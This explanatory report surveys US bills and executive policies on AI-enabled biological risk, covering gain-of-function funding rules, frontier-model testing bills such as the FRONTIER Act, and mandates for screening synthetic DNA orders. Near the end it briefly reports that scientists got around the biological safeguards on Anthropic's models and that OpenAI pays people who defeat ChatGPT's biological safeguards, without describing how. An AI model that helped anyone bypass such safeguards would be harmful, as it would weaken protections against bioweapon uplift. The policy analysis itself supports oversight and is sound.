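# US congressional bills on AI-enabled biological risk and research oversight

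## How the US oversees risky biology, and where AI falls

Since 2023, members of the US Congress have introduced several bills meant to make it harder for anyone, with or without artificial intelligence, to produce a dangerous pathogen. The Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act (2023) would order the government to study how AI models might help someone make such a pathogen. The Securing Gene Synthesis Act (2023) would require companies that sell synthetic DNA, made to order from a digital sequence, to screen what their customers request. The Risky Research Review Act (2024, reintroduced in 2025) would stop federal agencies from funding certain experiments until a new board approves them.

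The bills would all add to a system that Congress mostly did not write. No single federal law governs biosafety (preventing laboratory accidents) and biosecurity (preventing theft and deliberate misuse). The Congressional Research Service, in *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), described oversight as a mixture of law, federal guidance and self-governance, in which only the Federal Select Agent Program carries enforceable legal penalties.

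### The Select Agent Program

The program grew out of a 1995 case in which a microbiologist bought three vials of plague bacteria by mail after lying about the reason, and was convicted of mail and wire fraud. The next year, Congress passed a law requiring a list of dangerous agents and rules for transferring them. It tightened the rules in 2001 and 2002, after the anthrax attacks killed five people.

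The Federal Select Agent Program regulates the possession, use and transfer of 63 agents and toxins, including the anthrax bacterium, the smallpox virus and ricin. Its rules apply regardless of who funds the research. In 2024 the program had 230 registered organizations and carried out 196 inspections. Anyone who wants to work with a listed agent must first go through an FBI security check. According to the program's *FAQ*, an individual can be fined up to $250,000 for a violation and an organization up to $500,000, and a person who knowingly possesses a listed agent without registering faces up to five years in prison. The maximum is ten years for a "restricted person", someone the law bars from any access.

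The select agent program covers only the agents on its list, and SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, is not on it. The program regulates physical material. The RNA genome of the original SARS virus counts as a select agent because it can give rise to infectious virus, but a laboratory does not have to register a file containing the same sequence. The regulations also place no specific restriction on publishing research about select agents.

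### Rules attached to research money

Most other oversight works through grants. A federal policy on laboratory research does not have the force of law, but it becomes mandatory in practice once an agency writes it into the terms of an award, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024). A laboratory that breaks the terms can lose its funding, but such terms generally do not apply to laboratories that have never taken federal money.

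The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of biomedical research, has long made compliance with its guidelines on genetically engineered material a condition of award. The guidelines can bind a whole university, including projects that NIH does not fund. In August 2026 NIH (2026) proposed to replace them with a broader policy on biohazards, which would also be a condition of award.

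In May 2024, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) tried to merge several older policies on the riskiest experiments into one. The resulting policy (United States Government, 2024) had two categories and covered both dual use research of concern and work on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential.

- **Category 1** was dual use research of concern, usually shortened to DURC: life sciences research whose results someone could misapply, with little or no change, to do serious harm. Work fell into this category if it involved an agent on a specified list, if experts would expect one of nine outcomes (easier spread, say, or resistance to treatment), and if the institution or the funder judged that it met the DURC definition. The institution and the funding agency both reviewed it.
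- **Category 2** was research likely to yield a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential, meaning one that experiments have made more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity, so that it could seriously threaten public health. People often call this gain-of-function research. It needed a further review at the level of the federal department.

The policy addressed in silico research, which is done by computer without handling a physical organism, under the heading of research outside its scope. OSTP encouraged institutions to oversee computational work, including work with AI, if it could produce models "directly enabling the design" of an enhanced pandemic pathogen or a novel agent or toxin. Institutions were to weigh the benefits and risks before starting and consider how to share the results and data. This guidance was voluntary, and it applied to such models whether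 or not anyone intended to build what the models designed.

### Executive Order 14292

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025, and universities had spent a year preparing for it. On May 5 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), which gave OSTP 120 days to revise or replace the policy. Two days later NIH, the universities' largest funder, rescinded its notice on carrying out the policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025).

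The order directed OSTP to write guidance ending federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research by foreign entities in countries of concern (it names China as an example) and in other countries with inadequate oversight. It also called for suspending such research in the United States until the new policy was ready. It defined the research by seven outcomes, including greater transmissibility, a changed host range and re-creating an extinct agent. Violators could lose their current grants and be ineligible for new ones for up to five years.

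The order does not mention AI, but it gave OSTP 180 days to draw up a strategy for dangerous research that the government does not fund, and a legislative proposal to fill any gaps in its legal authority.

The 120 days ran out in early September 2025. That December, a witness, Dr. Pannu, told a House subcommittee that OSTP had still not released its policy on gain-of-function research and suggested that Congress ask where it was (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *O&I Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI and Biotechnology*, 2025).

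### The July 2026 policy

It arrived on July 20, 2026, when the United States Government (2026) issued its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. OSTP gave up the list of pathogens and kept the list of outcomes. Any research with a biological agent now counts as dangerous gain-of-function research if it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of the seven outcomes, and if it could also have "significant negative societal consequences". The government will not fund it. Research that could potentially lead to one of those outcomes may still get money, but only after a single independent review body has looked at it to make sure that it stays on the right side of the definition. That body makes a recommendation, and the funding agency decides. (The board in the Risky Research Review Act is a separate proposal, which would rest on statute.)

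Much of the enforcement depends on signed statements. Lead researchers attest whether their proposal meets either definition, and an official at the institution certifies the application. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year. If a project unexpectedly becomes the prohibited kind, the researcher must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. The five-year ban from the executive order also applies. Agencies are also supposed to make compliance "material" to payment under the False Claims Act, the main federal law against defrauding the government, so a university that certifies falsely may face a fraud suit as well as the loss of its grants.

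The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) objected to the breadth of the definitions and warned that shutting down such broadly defined research would hamper the response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Allen Segal, an ASM officer, argued for spending on safer facilities and training instead.

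The policy covers a design from computational research once a proposal contains "plans to create or modify a biological agent" from it and the work would meet either gain-of-function definition. Purely computational research, including developing models and software and using them to design novel forms of biological agents, "is not prohibited by this policy unless ...". Roughly, research involves an entity of concern if it takes place in a country of concern, or if it takes place elsewhere outside the United States and is done by an institution or individual that the government has listed.

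Suppose a university group with a federal grant trains a model to propose changes to a flu virus that would help it spread. Training the model, running it and saving the designs are not prohibited. Once the group writes a proposal to make one of those viruses, the policy applies in full, as it would if a person had thought of the change. If a partner laboratory in a country of concern does the modelling, federal funding is unavailable from the start.

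The 2026 policy's definition of "significant negative societal consequences" allows for an information hazard, in which information does harm by itself, but the policy still covers only work with physical agents. Its only addition on AI is an interagency group that OSTP will convene to monitor developments where biology and AI meet. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) also distinguishes between monitoring the technology and barring funding for its use. The 2026 policy is stricter than the 2024 policy almost everywhere else, but it is less demanding of model builders because it omits the earlier advice to assess dual-use models.

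Two further limits help explain why Congress is involved. Institutions that take federal life sciences money must report risky work even when other funds pay for it, but those that take none are only strongly encouraged to follow the rules, with a hint that ignoring them could hurt their chances of getting federal money later. The United States Government also conceded in a footnote that "additional statutory action is required" to stop all dangerous gain-of-function research by US entities. The executive branch can set conditions on its own grants, but it generally needs a law to bind a company that wants no grant.

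The policy was also not fully in force by early December 2026. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to finish their guidance, and the 2025 suspension continues until the guidance and the review system exist. The White House issued a separate policy on synthetic DNA orders in November 2026.

### Chatbots, design tools and physical organisms

"AI" in this debate covers two kinds of software. General chatbots, such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions in ordinary language on almost any subject. The usual worry about them is "uplift", meaning that a person with modest training gets explanations and troubleshooting that once required an experienced colleague. Biological design tools, often AI models trained on biological data, predict or design proteins or genetic sequences. Their output, a sequence or a structure, means little to a layperson, so the worry is more about what a skilled user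 could make, including things that do not exist in nature and that current safeguards might not recognize. The Congressional Research Service cited a warning from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, that the tools for screening DNA orders could miss novel sequences designed by AI.

A rule that applies only to the largest general-purpose models might leave out a small, specialized protein model, and a rule about tools trained on biological data might leave out a chatbot that learned its biology from textbooks. It is also getting harder to separate general-purpose AI from biological design tools, since people now use them together and some automated laboratories can run experiments with very little human involvement. No federal statute gives any agency broad authority over AI in biology.

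A design is only information, and somebody still has to turn it into physical DNA, get that DNA working inside a cell or a virus, and test whether it does what the model predicted. Often it will not, and the Congressional Research Service pointed out that AI-generated designs may not be viable at all. At the December 2025 hearing, Representative Diana Harshbarger spoke of a "digital to physical barrier".

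That barrier is the best argument for regulating at the physical step. Most designs are harmless or useless, the same tools help to develop medicines, and DNA suppliers and laboratories are easier to inspect than files. The opposing argument is that nobody can recall a dangerous design or a capable model once it is published, and whoever does the physical work may be in a laboratory that no grant condition covers. This argument gets stronger as the physical work gets easier, and automation is making at least some of that work easier.

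### How a bill becomes law, or doesn't

A member of Congress introduces a bill in the House or the Senate, and a colleague sometimes introduces a matching text, called a companion bill, in the other chamber. The bill then goes to a committee, and most bills get no further because the committee does not have to act. If it does act, it may hold a hearing and amend the text before voting to report the bill, which means sending it to the full chamber. The full chamber does not have to vote on it either. Both chambers must pass identical text before the president can sign it. Sponsors sometimes attach their text to a larger bill that Congress is very likely to pass, such as the annual defense authorization.

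Each Congress lasts two years, and any bill that has not become law by the end expires. A sponsor can reintroduce it in the next Congress, where it gets a new number. The 118th Congress ran from January 2023 to January 2025. The 119th ends in early January 2027, so a bill still pending in December 2026 has only weeks left.

Three questions help in comparing the bills, whatever stage they reached:

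1. **Does it name AI?** This says less than it seems to. A bill can name AI and ask only for a report, while a rule on DNA orders can catch an AI-designed sequence without using the term.
2. **Does it put a duty on those who build or use a model?** The duty could instead fall on a government department, a DNA seller or a grant applicant. Under the July 2026 policy it falls on federally funded researchers and their institutions, and a company that only develops a model, without federal research money, has none.
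3. **Does it cover the design itself, or only the physical product?** The July 2026 policy waits for a plan to make the agent, except where an entity of concern is involved. A bill that covered designs would have to say which ones, and how anyone could tell before building them.

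## Bills aimed at AI models: risk studies and duties on developers

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* (2023), or S. 2399, is about a page long. Its only section besides the short title would add one paragraph to the legal duties of the Assistant Secretary for Preparedness and Response, the official in the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) who leads federal preparation for health emergencies.

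### What the 2023 bill would have required

The bill's only mandatory sentence requires the Assistant Secretary to "conduct risk assessments and implement strategic initiatives or activities" to address whether anyone could use advances in AI, intentionally or not, to develop new pathogens, viruses, bioweapons or chemical weapons. It lists open-source models and large language models (the technology behind chatbots) only as examples, so the Assistant Secretary could also study biological design tools.

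The rest is optional. The initiatives "may include" regular monitoring of global biological catastrophes, meaning those that could suddenly kill enormous numbers of people and do lasting damage to governments and economies. They may also include a summary of the risk assessment in the National Health Security Strategy, the government's plan for public health emergencies. So the Assistant Secretary would have to make an assessment but would not have to publish it or send it to Congress. Akin Gump's *Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* (2023), a law firm's summary, described monitoring and a report as requirements, though the bill requires neither. The bill also sets no deadline and provides no new money.

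The bill places no duties on AI developers and gives the Assistant Secretary no power to demand access to a model. If a company's own tests found that its new chatbot could guide a beginner through growing a dangerous virus, the company could still release it immediately without telling anyone. The Assistant Secretary could start studying the chatbot once it was public.

The sponsors were Senators Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican. Representatives Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, and Dan Crenshaw, a Texas Republican, led the House companion, H.R. 4704. (Akin Gump's page gives the number as H.R. 4702, which belongs to a different bill.)

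In the announcement from his office (2023), Senator Markey argued that the government had fallen behind on dangerous technologies before and should not do so again, and Budd wanted it to start preparing. Four organizations endorsed the bill: the Institute for Progress, the Federation of American Scientists, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. A month earlier, Markey and Senator Gary Peters had asked the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit agency, for a separate study of the harms of generative AI.

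### The sister bill and what became of both

Budd and Markey introduced a second bill the same week, led by Budd. S. 2346, the U.S. Senate's *Strategy for Public Health Preparedness and Response to Artificial Intelligence Threats* (2023), required more of the government than the first. It gave the Secretary of HHS 180 days to send Congress a strategy for addressing misuse of AI that threatens national health security. The strategy had to define the Secretary's responsibilities, set goals with measures of success, identify gaps in public health capabilities and propose ways to fill them. It also had to cover, at a minimum, the development of biological weapons and the design of viruses and bacteria that resist treatment.

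S. 2346 assumed that AI could help someone make a pathogen, which S. 2399 had left open, and focused on how to respond. It required the Secretary to consult people who develop medical countermeasures as well as AI experts. Neither bill put any duty on AI companies.

Both bills went to the Senate health committee and stayed there. AIP's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* lists only one action for the House companion, its introduction on July 18, 2023. All three bills expired when the 118th Congress ended in January 2025.

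Budd and Markey reintroduced the strategy bill with the same wording the next month as S. 501, the U.S. Senate's *Strategy for Public Health Preparedness and Response to Artificial Intelligence Threats* (2025). It has not left committee, according to PolicySoup's *Strategy for Public Health Preparedness and Response to Artificial Intelligence Threats*. Nobody seems to have reintroduced the risk assessment bill.

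The text of the two 2023 bills, S. 2346 and S. 2399, probably did not become law as part of a larger bill. S. 501 would make the same edits to the same sentence of the Public Health Service Act as S. 2346, which would be pointless if a defense or pandemic law had already made them. The evidence for S. 2399 is weaker. LegiPlex, a bill-tracking site, lists both 2023 bills alongside S. 2333, a pandemic-preparedness bill from the same Congress, but such lists match bills by similarity and do not show that text moved between them. S. 2333 never became law in any case.

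### Two study bills from 2026

Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, introduced the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3952) on February 26, 2026 with Maria Cantwell, Marsha Blackburn and John Hickenlooper. The bill is mainly about standards and competitiveness, and would set up a center for AI standards inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). One of the center's seventeen listed functions is to examine safeguards against the unintended use of AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats.

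A separate part of the bill would have NIST and the Department of Energy run a testing program for AI systems, using national laboratories and, if necessary, classified facilities. The program's priorities would include biological threats. Its managers would also have to "take under consideration" whether their tests would work for AI systems trained mainly on biological sequence data that could help create a pandemic or a biological weapon. This is a rare direct reference to biological design tools in a bill of this kind, but it only requires the managers to consider them.

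Companies' participation is entirely voluntary. A developer may offer a model for testing, but the testing program cannot require anyone to disclose information, and the center gives the NIST director no new enforcement authority. Cantwell defended the approach on economic grounds, arguing that voluntary standards and new assessment tools would keep the United States ahead in AI-driven innovation, MeriTalk reported. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, and in November 2026 the Congressional Research Service still described it as a proposal that the next Congress might take up.

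The other bill, S. 4363, does not mention AI. Senators Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat, and Budd introduced it on April 21, 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Engineering Biology Readiness Act* (2026) would add a section on the risks of engineering biology to the next update of the government's biodefense threat assessment. It defines those risks to include the misuse of "methods, tools, or information", a phrase broad enough to cover design software and perhaps a chatbot's advice.

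S. 4363 would require more than S. 2399 did. The agencies would have to look for gaps in existing rules, recommend how to "establish and enforce safeguards", and send Congress detailed legislative proposals with a cost estimate. They would also have to consult life scientists who have had no federal grant or contract for five years, since grant conditions are least likely to apply to them. The main findings would be unclassified. Senator Kaine, quoted in his office's *Kaine & Budd Introduce Bill to Boost Safety and Security*, wanted Congress to assess and reduce the risks while Americans kept the benefits of biotechnology.

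S. 4363 went to the Senate homeland security committee. A second provision extends annual briefings on the National Biodefense Strategy until five years after the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2027 is enacted. Kaine and Budd both sit on the Armed Services Committee, so they may well have written the bill for inclusion in that act.

### Bills that would compel developers

On December 19, 2024, two weeks before the 118th Congress ended, Senator Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (S. 5616) with Jerry Moran, Jack Reed, Maggie Hassan and Angus King. FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish an AI safety office in Commerce* reported that the bill would create the office within the Department of Commerce. According to MacKenzie's *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*, the office would test frontier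 models, the most advanced general-purpose systems, for extreme risks before deployment. The article puts biological threats first among the dangers the bill addressed.

According to AGORA's summary of the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, the bill would have required developers to follow standards for cybersecurity and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to elicit harmful behavior from a model) and barred them from deploying risky models. With so little time left in that Congress, the bill was more a proposal for the next Congress to consider than a serious attempt to pass a law, and it expired without further action.

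In the next Congress, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced S. 2938 on September 29, 2025. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would apply to any AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The developer would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing program and give the department whatever it needed, which could include the code, the training data and the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). It would be illegal to deploy such a system without complying, including by releasing it as open source. The fine would be at least $1 million a day.

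The bill sets no minimum test result, however. A developer complies by taking part and supplying information, so a system that tested badly could still go on sale. The bill's stated purpose is to give Congress evidence for later rules, and the department would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight within 360 days. Chemical Facility Security News's *Review* (2025) said the information demands and the penalty already amounted to "a de facto regulatory scheme" that would grow into an active one.

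S. 2938 does not name biology either. The closest risk on its list for testing is that a foreign adversary, a terrorist group or another adversary of the US government turns a system into a weapon. Testers could reasonably include pathogens under this item, but they would not have to, and it would not cover an accident by a well-meaning scientist. The bill had made no progress after its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*.

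### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed of the binding bills is the FRONTIER Act, a House bill. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on July 23, 2026 with two Republicans and two Democrats (Office of Representative Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

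The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines catastrophic risk, its central term, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. One way a model could contribute is by giving help that "is not publicly available" with making or releasing a biological weapon. The definition excludes information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form.

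That exclusion may matter a great deal for chatbots. Textbooks may contain every fact a beginner needs, but they do not provide the patient troubleshooting that creates uplift. A developer could argue that such help is publicly available, a regulator could argue that it is not, and the definition does not clearly settle the question.

The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its duties grow with the size of the company:

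- Any developer of such a model must publish a report when it deploys a new one, and must report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.
- A large developer must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and pay for a yearly outside audit of whether it does. "Large" means more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years.
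- A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, must also hire an assessor licensed by the government. At least twice a year the assessor judges whether the company's protections are good enough.

The duty to test for biological risk starts only at the second level, where a large developer sets its own risk thresholds and checks its models against them. The assessor for a very large developer must decide whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is the bill's standard for acceptable protection. A very useful model could meet that standard with a biological risk that would be unacceptable in a less useful one.

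Most violations would carry a penalty of up to $1 million per day. In an emergency, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use, but only after finding a present or impending catastrophic risk.

King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, called the bill the most promising proposal so far because it licenses assessors and does not write technical standards into law. This approach depends on good assessors, but companies would choose their own. Rules on conflicts of interest and the threat of losing their license are meant to keep assessors honest. Assessors would also be immune from nearly all lawsuits if a model they had reviewed caused a catastrophe.

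LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* shows the bill, H.R. 9925, pending in two House committees. It grew out of a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act, which the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported industry complaints about the draft's "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing requirements. The FRONTIER Act would override state laws that put new duties on AI developers in the areas it covers, according to BillTrack50. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor, called the bill "not perfect" but wanted something that could pass in this Congress.

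### What OpenAI endorsed

Reuters' *OpenAI soutient les projets de loi présentés au Congrès américain concernant l'IA* (2026) reports that OpenAI endorsed three bipartisan bills on September 15, 2026: the Scale Biology Act, the AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act and the Web of Biological Data Act. OpenAI expects them to help keep AI from speeding up the threat of biological weapons and synthetic viruses. It also backed one provision of the FRONTIER Act, which would require leading developers to bring in independent assessors.

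Judging by their names, none of the three bills appears to impose a duty on AI companies. The AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act appears to be S. 4069, which Young introduced in March 2026. It would have NIST write standards to make certain biological datasets ready for use in AI models. Better data could help with vaccines and early detection, and ABC Color's *OpenAI respalda proyectos de ley en EEUU sobre IA* (2026) described the endorsed bills as dealing with defensive technology as well as with the risks. But making biological data easier for AI to use should also make biological models more capable, for harmful purposes as well as helpful ones, so it is strange to present the bill mainly as protection against bioweapons.

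OpenAI's support for outside assessors is more significant, because the company would itself have to submit to them. A week earlier, it had asked Congress for mandatory national rules that would include evaluation before deployment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*).

### Whether to study first

The case for studying the risks first rests on uncertainty. Useful and dangerous biology overlap, and many AI-generated designs will not work. Evidence from actual use is also ambiguous. The Congressional Research Service noted that Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reported in September 2026 that working scientists had got around the biological safeguards on its models. Anthropic did not say that they meant any harm. The report is evidence that the safeguards can be bypassed, but not that anyone came closer to making a weapon.

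An early law can also lock in the wrong measure. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would allow changes to the 10²⁶ threshold only with the approval of Congress, and the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department raise the number but not lower it. Developers have repeatedly found ways to get the same abilities from less computing power. If they do so again, dangerous models could fall below the threshold, with no quick way to bring them back under the law.

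A voluntary study could miss much of the best evidence, because the companies hold it. They can test a model before anyone outside has seen it, and they know how people try to misuse it. S. 2399 would have given officials no right to this evidence. Hawley and Blumenthal's compulsory testing is a better answer to uncertainty, because it gets the government the facts without deciding the final rules in advance. Its drawback is that companies would have to trust the Department of Energy with their most valuable secrets.

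Binding duties also look less burdensome than they did in 2023. OpenAI published a framework for assessing biological and other risks in May 2026 and offers up to $50,000 to people who can defeat ChatGPT's biological safeguards. Anthropic proposed in June that frontier developers should have to test their models, publish the findings and answer to a government agency. Companies like these are already doing much of the work that a law would require. A law would matter more for a competitor that skips this work, or for a company that later wants to break its own promises.

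The binding bills are much weaker on biological design tools. The FRONTIER Act covers only general-purpose models, so it excludes a specialized protein model regardless of its training compute. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill has no such limit, but its threshold is 10²⁶ training operations, and biological models have generally needed far fewer. S. 3952 mentions biological models but makes testing voluntary. A university group or small company that built a powerful tool for redesigning viruses would probably have no duty to test it under any of the bills still pending.

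## Bills that would screen orders for synthetic DNA

A virus designed on a computer can infect people only after someone makes its genetic material. Most laboratories order DNA from a company that builds it, and some make it themselves on a benchtop synthesizer. In gene synthesis screening, the seller compares the ordered sequence with known dangerous sequences and finds out who the customer is before filling the order. The check is the same whether the design came from a chatbot, a specialized protein model or a person with a textbook. A screening law could therefore catch designs from the small biological design tools that the FRONTIER Act and similar bills do not cover.

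The idea of screening DNA orders is older than the current worry about AI. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to 2002, when scientists showed that they could make poliovirus by chemical synthesis. Within a few years private developers had written screening software for DNA companies. Several of those companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 to develop common safeguards, and HHS issued guidance in 2010. All of this was voluntary. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025), some sellers, including some in the United States, skip screening to save money and can then undercut those that pay for it.

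Screening is also more likely to miss a sequence that AI has redesigned while keeping its harmful function, because most systems look for resemblance to known pathogens and toxins. The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* concluded that the government has to both require screening and improve it. The bills differ considerably in how much they would do of either.

### One order under the Securing Gene Synthesis Act

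The *Securing Gene Synthesis Act* (S. 2400) is the strict, early version of these bills. Senator Markey introduced it in July 2023, the same month as the AI risk assessment bill, and Representative Eshoo led the House companion, H.R. 4702. The act would amend the section of law underlying the Select Agent Program and have HHS write the rules.

If a university laboratory with a federal grant orders a gene proposed by a design tool, the seller would have to screen the order. The bill covers any company, including foreign companies, that makes synthetic DNA or RNA for delivery to a customer in the United States. It also covers US distributors and the manufacturers of synthesis machines. HHS could exempt whole classes of business after weighing the costs and benefits.

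The order must also meet a minimum length. The bill sets this at the shortest length that allows "an unambiguous analysis of such product's potential misuse", without giving a number. This excludes the very short pieces that laboratories use as everyday reagents. HHS could presumably lower the threshold as screening tools improved. The definition fits novel designs poorly, though, because nobody may be able to say unambiguously what a new sequence does, however long it is.

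Above the threshold, the seller would have to follow a protocol for detecting misuse. HHS would choose the protocol after comparing the risks, costs and benefits of the alternatives. It would also verify, or provisionally verify, that sellers and machine makers follow the rules, and could charge fees for enforcement. The bill does not specify audits or tests.

Federal agencies and anyone who receives federal funds, such as a university with federal funding, would have to buy synthetic DNA and synthesis machines only from verified suppliers. A seller would still have to screen an order from a start-up with no federal money, but the start-up would be free to look for an unverified seller.

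The penalty is the weakest part. A violator could lose its federal research funding or have it withheld until it complied. But the penalty clause cites the paragraph on fees instead of the next paragraph, which contains the rule about buying from verified suppliers. This looks like a drafting error. Under the literal text, a laboratory that bought from an unverified supplier would keep its grant. A seller without federal research money would also lose nothing under this clause, although the select agent law's existing fines would probably apply to it.

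The bill never mentions AI. A duty to detect "misuse" is broad enough to cover an AI-designed sequence, but the bill has no specific provision to help sellers recognize one. It went to the Senate health committee and expired in January 2025.

### Guidance and voluntary standards

Senators John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, and Ted Budd introduced a milder bill, S. 2356, a day before S. 2400. The U.S. Congress' *Gene Synthesis Safety and Security Act* (2023) would give HHS a year to update its guidance for DNA sellers. The guidance would recommend ways to screen sequences and customers, build safeguards into synthesis machines and keep records of orders. Sellers would not have to follow the guidance. HHS would also maintain a list of sequences of concern, survey the industry and offer technical help. The same guidance language appeared in a larger bill before the U.S. Congress (2023),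 but S. 2356 expired with the other bills.

H.R. 3029, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act, has advanced furthest and would require even less of sellers. Representatives Andrea Salinas, an Oregon Democrat, and Rich McCormick, a Georgia Republican, introduced it in April 2025. An earlier version, H.R. 9194, cleared the House science committee in September 2024, according to Tech Policy Press' *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2024), but expired when that Congress ended.

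The bill would have NIST test how accurate screening is, work out how to secure databases of dangerous sequences, and develop ways for sellers to demonstrate that their systems work. NIST would also convene a consortium of companies, universities, nonprofits and customers to agree on best practices. The bill allots $5 million a year for 2027 through 2031, from money already authorized for NIST. Unlike the two 2023 bills, it mentions AI, and would require NIST's standards for engineering biology to cover "risks associated with the use of artificial intelligence".

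The House passed H.R. 3029, as amended, on July 20, 2026, under a fast-track procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. The Congressional Record's *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2026) shows no recorded vote. Salinas told the House that AI systems for designing sequences made safeguards more urgent. Brian Babin, the science committee's chairman, emphasized that the bill created no new regulatory regime. The Senate received the bill the next day and sent it to the Commerce Committee. BillTrack50's *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* had listed no later action by late July, and the bill is not law.

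H.R. 3029 addresses the quality of screening but would not require companies to screen. Better standards would not stop someone who orders from a company that doesn't screen. They would still be useful groundwork for a mandate, which would need a way to tell good screening from bad.

### The Cotton-Klobuchar bill

The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741) would do both. Senators Tom Cotton (R-Arkansas) and Amy Klobuchar (D-Minnesota) introduced it on January 29, 2026. It would make the Department of Commerce the regulator and give it a year to issue binding rules.

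The bill covers anyone who makes and sells synthetic DNA or RNA to people in the United States, and anyone who makes and sells synthesis machines to them, including resellers. Who funds the buyer does not matter. The university's order and the start-up's order would go through the same steps:

- The seller screens the sequence against a list of sequences of concern that Commerce maintains.
- The seller can also submit information about a suspicious order, with the customer's privacy protected, to a shared system that looks for a dangerous design split among several suppliers.
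- The seller verifies that the customer is who they claim to be and has a legitimate use for the material. Universities and other institutions with a good record could get a faster review.

Commerce would audit sellers and test them at random intervals by placing deceptive orders to see whether they catch them (red-teaming). A seller that failed would get a grace period to fix the problem before losing its certification. The Attorney General could also sue over breaches of the screening rules, and a court could order a violator to stop or impose damages of up to $500,000 for an individual and $750,000 for a company. The bill also requires recipients of federal funds to buy from compliant sellers, but sets no fine for breaking that rule.

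The preamble to S. 3741 warns that the growing ability to design "novel nucleic acid sequences" may help bad actors develop new pathogens, but the bill does not mention AI. Neither does *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework* (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, 2026). However, *US lawmakers introduce bill to screen sales of potentially dangerous synthetic DNA* (Idaho Business Review, 2026) reported that lawmakers were concerned about AI-designed genes.

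A more useful provision of the bill would direct NIST to write guidelines for deciding whether a novel sequence is dangerous, and to build prototype models that predict what a sequence does. These models would almost certainly be AI systems. Sellers, however, would be legally required to screen only for what is on the list. A harmful design that resembles nothing on the list could pass legally until Commerce added it, so the bill includes a fast procedure for provisional additions. Commerce would also have to review the rules at least every two years.

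The bill would also have NIST run a "sandbox", a protected setting for trying out biosecurity tools and forms of oversight. It would give OSTP 90 days to assess federal biosecurity oversight and plan how to streamline it.

Representatives August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, and Chrissy Houlahan, a Pennsylvania Democrat, introduced the House's own bill, H.R. 10197, on August 31, 2026, and it went to the Energy and Commerce Committee (Congressional Record, 2026). Its official title refers to the security of nucleic acid synthesis "in interstate and foreign commerce". That suggests a rule for the whole market, because Congress can regulate commerce without attaching conditions to grants. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* (2026) recorded no committee activity at the start of September.

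Both bills were still pending on November 12, when the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, published *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* In it, the group urged the sponsors to merge the two bills and aim for enactment early in the next Congress, which implies that neither is likely to pass in this one.

### The November 2026 policy

The White House acted before Congress, issuing the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening on November 5, 2026, 15 months after the deadline in Executive Order 14292. The policy replaces a 2024 framework that also relied on conditions attached to research funding, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

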